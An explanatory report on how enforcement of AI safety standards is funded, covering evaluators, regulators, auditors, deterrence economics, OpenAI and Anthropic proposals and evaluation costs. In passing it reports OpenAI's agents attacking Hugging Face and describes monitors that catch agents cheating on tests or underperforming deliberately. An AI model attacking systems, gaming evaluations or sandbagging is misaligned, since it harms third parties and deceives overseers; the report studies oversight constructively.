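# Paying for the enforcement of AI safety standards: the funding of evaluators and verifiers

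## What does checking an AI safety standard involve?

An AI safety standard is a requirement on how a company tests, secures, reports on or releases an AI model. Some standards are voluntary, but a growing number are law. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois all place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of the day (frontier models). The details vary, but a developer must generally look for serious dangers in a new model and record what it found.

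A company can publish a reassuring report after poor tests, or after none. A safety standard changes little unless someone outside the company can find that out and act on it. That person needs a salary, computing power and access to the model, which is the basis for the claim that nobody can enforce a safety standard without funding. The claim does not imply that funding is enough.

### Evaluation, verification and enforcement

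In a dangerous-capability test, testers give a model tasks such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and score how much real help it gives. This is a form of evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Verification means that an outsider checks a result the developer reports, such as a low score on this test, against evidence the developer does not control. Enforcement means imposing a consequence on a developer that has not met a requirement.

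"Verification" has more than one meaning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance a figure for the computing power used in training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use it for checking that all parties follow agreed rules. A developer that admits to skipping a required test would pass verification in the first sense but not the second, because its claim is true but it broke the rule. Verification also overlaps with evaluation in practice, because the surest way to verify a test score is often to run the test again.

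### From rule to consequence

A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities before release involves five steps: someone writes the rule, the developer reports, someone checks the report, an authority establishes a breach, and a consequence follows.

Legislatures and their agencies write the standards. Article 55 of the AI Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*) requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to attack their own models in search of weaknesses. Writing those protocols takes technical staff who can tell a revealing test from an easy one, and the work must be repeated when models outgrow the tests. California's SB 53 leaves more of this to the companies. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state holds it to that. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but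 Verify* that because the companies have much of the expertise, they design the safety practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The state has less to draft, but its checkers must assess each company against a different framework.

The developer then reports on its tests. California requires a public "transparency report" before or at a model's release, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers also send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Most of the cost at this point falls on the developer, which runs the tests and writes them up, but the authority still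 needs secure storage for confidential documents and people who can understand them. If the report comes out on release day, those who depend on it can't check the tests before the public has the model unless an agreement or a law gives them earlier access.

Checking can involve very different amounts of work. An official can confirm that the developer's report exists and covers the required headings, an expert can ask for the records behind it, or a team can test the model itself with tasks the developer has not seen. European law provides for all of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the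 Commission can demand access to source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the infrastructure that hosts it, and potentially every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also require the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation.

Using such powers takes engineers, test designers, computing power and enough security to protect material that thieves would want. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free. The figure gives some idea of the sums involved, but it is a poor guide to the price of a routine check because METR was investigating an incident rather than running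 a test before release.

California has no system this elaborate. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state's law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. ARI is an advocacy group that favours stronger rules.

If a checker reruns a test and gets a much worse result than the developer reported, that result is evidence, but an authority with legal power still has to establish a breach. In the EU, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a written reply, and gives the company access to the file under rules that protect other firms' secrets. In California, the Attorney General has to go to court. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*,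 reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a private watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for "loss of control" dangers. The watchdog can publicize its allegation, but only the Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The state gets a tip for free, but to prove it, the state has to pay for investigators, expert witnesses and lawyers as capable as the developer's.

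A company that breaches a standard can be fined or have its model kept off the market. The maximum fine in Europe is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that allows up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. Both state laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single California fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can also keep a model off the market on an initial finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. Announcing a fine or a ban costs the authority little, but it also has to pay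 to defend the decision in court and make sure that the company obeys.

### Reporting computing power

A second kind of requirement concerns the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetical steps on numbers with a decimal point. The Illinois law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and California and New York use the same measure. A compute report helps to settle who has to follow the other rules, so a developer just above the line has a reason to understate the figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because it can be counted and because frontier training needs so much of it, in large data centres that are hard to hide. Few companies have enough of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC,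 makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. In one scheme that the Board describes, developers would notify a government before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power would verify the notice before granting access. The five steps are the same as for a capability test, but the checker works with records of chips, electricity and rented capacity. Converting those records into a count of operations is a separate problem with its own costs.

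### Three kinds of checker

Government institutes are research bodies inside the state. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It cannot fine anyone, and it works with unreleased models because their developers agree to it. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by AISI and its American counterpart that found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. These evaluations led to safer models without any enforcement, though the companies chose whether to fix the problems.

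Britain announced the first such institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, around the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and built it from a taskforce set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own the same week and placed it in the Commerce Department. Japan, Singapore and Canada followed in 2024, and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The British and American institutes were later renamed as the politics changed. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and a few months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026). Budgets have differed widely among the institutes.

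A regulator, unlike an institute, has the legal power to demand information and impose penalties. The AI Office gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers' duties had already applied for a year, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains, but during that year the office could not have fined a developer under those rules, whatever its budget. On 31 July the EU presented an enforcement team of 38, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

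Third-party auditors work outside both the developer and the government. From 2028 Illinois will require each large developer to hire one every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements, and the state's Attorney General decides whether to sue. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI companies, argue that with private auditors the public would not have to rely on developers to grade themselves, or wholly on governments for expertise and speed. They concede that developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an outside assessment that uses confidential information. Developers have even more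 influence when they pay the auditor.

The roles can overlap. The AI Office may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with a developer in at least the preceding 12 months.

### Why a country might want checkers of its own

Local capacity means people, tools and legal powers inside the jurisdiction whose rules are being enforced. British and American institutes already test the leading models, so a finance ministry elsewhere may well ask why it should pay for more.

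Legal powers stop at national borders. Officials in Brasília can learn of a worrying result from AISI, but AISI cannot order a company to do anything under Brazilian law. Languages and uses of AI also differ between countries. A test of a model's safeguards in English does not measure how well they work in Yoruba or Tamil, and a country whose clinics rely on a chatbot has reasons to test its medical advice that other countries may not share. Ziosi expects many governments to want confidence that models were properly tested before release, and to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

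Foreign findings may also be unavailable. Illinois will require developers to publish their audit reports, but in redacted form. Some developers already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, with good reason, since publication could help an attacker. Even the EU has had trouble getting information. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. This is one politician's complaint about an incident rather than a test result, but the EU has some of the widest legal powers over AI developers anywhere, and a smaller country has less to bargain with.

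Countries don't all have to repeat every test. If foreign testers will share their results, a country could use those and spend its own money mainly on people who can interpret them and lawyers who can act on them. Some expertise must still be local under EU rules. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and at least 80% of them must come from the EU or closely associated European states.

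### When is the money really there?

In US law, Congress authorises a sum when it permits an agency to spend up to that amount on some purpose, and appropriates a sum when it provides the money in a separate act. An agency with an authorisation of $50 million but no appropriation has no money to hire staff. States have similar arrangements. SB 53 creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and requires a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that this is "subject to budget appropriation".

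It also matters whether the money comes once or every year. A single grant can buy equipment or pay for one investigation, as OpenAI's free credits did for METR. It cannot support a permanent staff, and specialists whom developers would hire have little reason to stay in a job that ends with the grant. Illinois has chosen a recurring source by allowing its emergency management agency to charge large developers fees that cover the cost of administering the law. The work recurs because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

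## Why does a standard need a funded checker?

Thorough safety testing takes staff time and computing power, and a bad result can hold up a release while competitors sell theirs. A company that cuts its tests short saves money and avoids falling behind. Many developers would test properly anyway, because their managers believe in it or their staff would object if they didn't, but a legal standard also has to work on the companies that wouldn't.

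### The deterrence calculation

Since Gary Becker wrote about the economics of crime in 1968, economists have often treated obeying a rule as a calculation. A company guided only by cost complies when the expected penalty for a breach is larger than the gain, G. The expected penalty is the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance, p, that the authority catches the company and makes it pay. The company therefore complies when p × F > G, or p > G ÷ F.

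Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer would save $5 million by skipping the hardest of its required tests, and that the penalty for skipping them is $50 million. Skipping them stops being profitable once the chance of a penalty reaches 10%, since 10% of $50 million is $5 million. Suppose also that the office enforcing the standard checks a report by sending a team to repeat some of the tests, and that the team has a 50% chance of finding a breach if there is one. The office then has to check 20% of the reports it receives to give each breach a 10% chance of being penalized. If it receives 40 reports a year, it must check eight, which costs $8 million a year at $1 million a check.

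The cost of enforcement depends on the quality of the checks as much as on the size of the penalty. If a check finds a breach only a quarter of the time, the office needs 16 checks and $16 million. A team that finds a breach 80% of the time needs only five checks, so it would be worth hiring even at $1.5 million a check. The original cost also doubles if half the breaches the office finds lead to no penalty in court.

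A legislature could try to save money on checks by raising the penalty, but it would still need a checker, because the expected penalty is zero if there is no chance of detection. At $500 million, the required chance falls to 1%, and one check a year would be enough. But a court may hesitate to impose a ruinous fine based on one disputed test, and a company that did nothing wrong has more to fear from a mistaken finding.

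If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of checking will deter a violation. With California's $1 million maximum, the chance of being caught in the example would have to be 500%. The gain may also be far more than $5 million when a developer is racing to release first. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses million-dollar fines as inadequate for frontier developers and doubts that even billion-dollar fines would be enough on their own.

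Eight checks can deter all 40 developers only if they can't guess which reports the office will pick. If it always picks the largest companies, everyone else can cheat safely. An office that succeeds in deterring cheating will find few breaches and collect few fines, which makes its budget easy to cut when a finance ministry is looking for savings.

The threat of a fine may deter cheating, but it won't reveal an error that a company doesn't know it is making. A company may run every test the law requires and still miss a dangerous ability because its testers set the wrong tasks. A second team might catch the error. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found flaws that developers then fixed. Finding honest mistakes requires checking every model, because an office that checks eight of 40 may deter every company from cheating but still leave the other 32 models with no outside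 check for mistakes.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

Catching mistakes before a model reaches the public requires examining every model of concern. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States do this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, would evaluate what each of the most capable models can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains before its public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

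Suppose CAISI has three teams, and each needs six weeks to evaluate a model. Together they finish 26 models a year. If developers submit 40, 14 are released without an evaluation, even though no developer has broken the law. Five teams could evaluate 43 a year, which would be enough if models arrived at even intervals, but they don't. If six models arrive in the same week and the time limit is eight weeks, five teams will finish five of them on time but won't finish the sixth until week 12. CAISI would therefore need enough teams that some are idle in quiet months.

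An evaluation might also take longer than the time allowed. A separate White House executive order that June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A six-week evaluation would exceed that limit even if a team were ready to start on every model immediately.

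The assumption of forty models a year may be too high. OpenAI wants the rule to cover only the most capable systems, with clear thresholds for when a new version needs a new evaluation. Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of the blueprint. If each developer submitted five models a year, the three teams could just keep up. The three teams could therefore be enough or far too few, depending on what Congress counts as a new model.

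Khan's main criticism is that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI is most likely to miss its deadlines when it is overloaded, and each missed deadline lets a model through. A government could also weaken the rule without amending it, by leaving CAISI posts empty. This is a realistic worry, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI in November as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

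OpenAI wants a deadline to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing a model in successive versions and learning from how people use each one. A long or unpredictable wait would discourage that and could delay a version that fixed a safety problem. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper", and its plan would let developers bring in outside testers before or during CAISI's review. It also thinks a new institution should take on duties gradually, so mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI asks Congress to make the office permanent, fund it sufficiently and let it hire quickly at competitive pay.

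Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly told reporters that until a robust evaluation system existed, it was too early to discuss making companies get government approval for new models (Politico, *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI*, 2026). OpenAI also has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed releases. It also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would ask Congress for more money for testing, so the company was not relying on the evaluator staying weak.

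People outside the company have defended the design too. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that having a civilian agency run the tests, mostly in unclassified ways, would keep them from becoming a licensing system. Mowshowitz finds it hard to object to an evaluation that has a time limit and can't block a release by itself, and expects that an alarming enough result would make the government and the companies act anyway. That is plausible for models that CAISI has examined, but there would be no such result for the 14 models it never examined.

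Anthropic (2026) published its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, eight days after OpenAI's. Developers would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review. A government agency would then look for violations. A missing evaluation would be a violation, as would an evaluation by someone who was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access. A finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards working, would also count. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

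Under Anthropic's plan, a shortage of evaluators counts against release. If an evaluator had two weeks to do six weeks' work, the agency could treat the result as a violation, whereas under OpenAI's plan the developer could go ahead. Anthropic presents the power to block as a set of options and says that governments could begin with something lighter. Its suggested safeguards against misuse include requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would make funded evaluators even more necessary, because the agency would need someone else's finding before it could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and suggests government money or a pooled fund to help build one.

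As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example with five teams, a six-week extension would move the deadline to week 14, giving CAISI time to finish evaluating the sixth model in week 12. An extension would not solve a permanent shortage. With three teams and 40 models a year, 14 models would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and evaluating those alone would take another 28 weeks. Khan therefore treats matching the funding to the number of evaluations as the other way to make the requirement meaningful.

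All these designs need the same number of evaluators to examine every model, but they differ in who bears the consequences of a shortage. If models are released automatically, the public bears the risk and the developer loses little. If a model can't be released until someone has evaluated it, the developer loses sales every week and has a strong reason to lobby for a bigger evaluation budget. But an administration could abuse a strict block to punish a company it disliked by leaving its model at the back of the queue. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim, but warns that OpenAI's plan also removes the only firm block on release.

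Congress has considered both approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The same month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and still presented the June blueprint as the way to get them. Lehane added that OpenAI expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if it would have designed them differently.

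### What inspections achieve in other fields

Frontier AI rules are too new for anyone to know whether outside checks change what developers do. The best evidence comes from older kinds of inspection, where researchers could compare workplaces or factories that differed mainly in whether an inspector had visited.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, much like a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The researchers measured how each group changed over time, according to a US Department of Labor review of the same title. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony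 to Congress. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or put firms out of business.

These results show what happens to a firm after an inspector visits, but not how much the threat of a visit improves safety, because firms in both groups faced that threat before the regulator chose which to inspect. The study therefore supports the argument about mistakes more directly than the deterrence calculation. An inspector can point out a hazard the employer overlooked, and the employer can fix it, although some employers may have acted because they feared a second visit.

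Extra inspections achieved much less in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that these plants became more than twice as likely as the comparison group to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were about five times the standard. The plants' compliance rose only slightly.

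The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Left to its own judgment, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model how the regulator works, and estimated that visits the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental results. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

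The experiment doubled the number of checks but did little to raise the chance of catching the plants that mattered most. An AI evaluation office could make the same mistake if it spent a larger budget on models chosen without regard to risk. It would probably do better to choose most of its targets based on past test results, incident reports and tips from staff. It could keep a few random checks so that no developer could be sure of avoiding one.

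Unlike the Indian regulator, AI evaluators have only a few frontier developers to watch, but their methods are weaker. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or progress towards AI that improves itself. Until such measures exist, extra checks for those dangers may find very little.

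### Would lawsuits, publicity or insiders be cheaper?

A sceptic might agree that someone has to hold developers to a standard but object to paying for a permanent evaluation office. Courts already exist, journalists and researchers read what companies publish, and a developer's own staff know more about its models than any inspector does.

If developers are liable for all the harm their models cause, they have a reason to test well without an official telling them how. Making it easier to sue would strengthen that reason, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October 2026 that a House Democrat had drafted a bill to do so. The threat of lawsuits works best when harms are common enough for companies to learn from, victims can prove who caused them, and the company can afford to pay.

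A catastrophe may meet none of these conditions, and a company that can't pay for all the damage may have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose that a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, that a developer has $20 billion, and that an extra round of testing would cost $10 million and cut the chance of the disaster from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. The testing would prevent an average of $25 million in damage, which is more than it costs. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the testing reduces its expected loss by only $5 million, and a developer that considers only its own costs would skip it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Large companies can pay more than small ones, but some of the disasters that worry governments could do more damage than any company could pay for.

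Lawsuits also come after the harm. As Khan notes, liability can't undo a disaster, and disclosure doesn't stop a release that the evaluator warned against. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but Khan notes that it leaves open how careful a developer must be, who may sue, and whether following the rules counts as a defence. Victims would also need evidence of what the developer tested and knew, which an evaluator's records would often supply. OpenAI itself does not want to rely mainly on liability; Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that CAISI could help to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward".

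Publishing test results costs the government very little, and it lets outside researchers look for gaps. But the developer chooses the tests, writes the report and decides what to leave out. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers could redact reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan thinks the annual audit would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, which would then need staff who can read it. Anthropic has supported state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough.

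Reputation depends on the same information. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes an early case in which Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document that sets out a model's abilities and limits, although it had committed to publishing such information. The omission embarrassed Google because anyone could see it. Outsiders can't so easily tell when a company has run a weak test and published a confident summary of it. The people at risk may also not be customers, in which case they can't punish the company by leaving.

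Competition makes it harder for companies to keep their safety promises. Ayobami cites a provision in a 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached, or came close to, a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. A company might reasonably want that freedom, since it might lose customers by holding back alone without making the world safer. But the public can't rely on a policy that depends on what rivals do as much as it could rely on a common rule.

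Whistleblowers can reveal what a public report leaves out, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want the law to protect employees who report serious concerns. An engineer may know that a manager cancelled a test or removed a bad result, which an outside team would need weeks to discover. But employees can only report what they know, so they can't report a danger that nobody at the company thought to test for. Employees who speak up also risk their careers, and Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk" precisely enough for an employee to rely on in a retaliation case.

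Tips would still make enforcement cheaper. In the original example, the office needed eight checks a year to give a cheating developer a 10% chance of paying the penalty. If whistleblowers exposed 4% of breaches before the office looked, and each tip led to a penalty, the office would need only five checks to reach the same 10%. At $1 million per check, that would save $3 million a year, less the cost of investigating the tips.

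## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier model?

Evaluating a frontier model can cost from a few hundred dollars, to run an existing automated test, to nearly $2 million, for a laboratory trial with human participants. The $1 million check in the previous example was hypothetical. An automated test scores the model on a fixed set of tasks, but the score can't show how much the model helps a person do difficult hands-on work, as a trial can. An institute that wants both kinds of evidence must also pay test designers, experts who do the same tasks for comparison, and engineers who keep the developer's secrets safe.

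### From access agreement to report

An evaluation that uses non-public information usually starts with a contract. Developers typically negotiate each contract separately, as Brundage and colleagues note, and the public rarely sees the terms. The two sides have to agree on which version of the model the evaluators will test, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off, and on what the developer may cut from the report. The first agreement with a company takes a lot of lawyers' time, but later agreements can reuse most of its terms.

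Next the evaluators choose their tests and set up the software that makes the model an agent, able to use tools and work through a task in many steps. They run each task several times, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test in which agents work at a computer's command line, has 89 tasks and allows five attempts at each, so one agent produces 445 records. Software marks most of them, but people still have to read some, because a low score may mean that a tool broke and a high one that the agent cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes automated monitors for catching cheating and deliberate underperformance, but someone has to look into what they flag.

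The evaluators then write a draft, and the developer corrects factual errors and asks for cuts before a public version comes out. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material.

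Only some of this work grows with the number of models. Each new model needs its own runs, review of the records and report. But a dozen models can share the same tests, human results and secure computing system, and the number of contracts depends more on the number of developers. An institute's cost per model should therefore fall as it tests more models, at least until the tests need replacing.

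### Running the tests

Short automated tests are cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used data from the same project and put the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

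Evaluations cost more when the tasks are longer. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, but more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models on a version that includes images. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt AI research problems, can cost over $300 in model usage and another $360 for a graphics processor.

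Even a small institute could afford any of these. It might struggle to pay for tasks that keep an agent busy for days. METR budgeted up to $10,000 per model for computing and operating costs when it tested six models on a single task, according to The Decoder. The agents had to shorten the training time of a small language model, after volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster. The $400,000 of credits that METR used on the Hugging Face attack would have paid for 500 of the $800 test runs.

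Evaluators can save money by stopping some runs early. *EarlyEval* does this by predicting from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed. On three benchmarks, it greatly reduced model usage while largely preserving the agents' scores and ranking. That is good enough for ranking agents, but it may be less suitable for testing whether they are dangerous. An agent that breaks into a network once in 50 attempts is still dangerous, and the software might stop the one run that would have succeeded.

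### Paying people to do the same tasks

If an agent solves 60% of a set of tasks, an official will want to know whether a competent professional would find them trivial or spend a week on each. To find out, evaluators pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, which gives a human baseline. METR uses their completion times to state a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes about half the time.

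METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for expert work in the speed-up task. At that rate, one person's attempt at an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and three attempts at each of 31 such tasks would cost about $112,000. An attempt at a month-long task (about 160 hours) costs $24,000, and the evaluators have to pay even if the person fails.

These prices may help explain why so many human baselines are missing. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the models' time horizons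 would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Rough baselines may therefore be enough for a government that wants to know how fast AI is improving. A law that applies once a model can do a week of expert work would need much better ones, because a developer could challenge the measurement in court.

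### The trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use a model's knowledge to get results in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus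 from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. They gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five people without them (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

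One of the trial's organisers, in an account published by METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The trial took four people more than a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for it along with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The organiser thinks cost is less of an obstacle than people assume, since LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million to build, although another, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost an estimated $0.4 million.

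A clearer answer would have cost more. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and they chose the size of the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting that gap. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 8.6 reflects the 90% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The expected rates give a little over 70 people per group, close to the 75 that the researchers settled on. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 350 per group, or 700 in all. If $1.2 million of the original cost was fixed and the rest rose with the number of participants, a trial that size would cost about $4.4 million. That split is a guess,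 although the organiser does say that most of the costs are fixed.

The organiser also says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. This is true if participants may use any model they like, as they could in this trial. But an evaluator who wants to know how much one particular model helps needs a separate group for it.

Money doesn't solve the problem of timing either. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the researchers published their results six months after the last session. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The 16 people interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), who run this kind of study, described the same difficulty with models that change partway through. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, fewer than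 the novice trial. METR's account proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests can still be trusted, and using those tests on each model in between. The author accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the weights.

### Staff and secure computing

Evaluators compete with AI companies for staff. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers often started at around $300,000, not counting shares. A government can attract some people for less pay because they believe in the work or want to see several companies' models, but it will still lose some of them just as they become useful.

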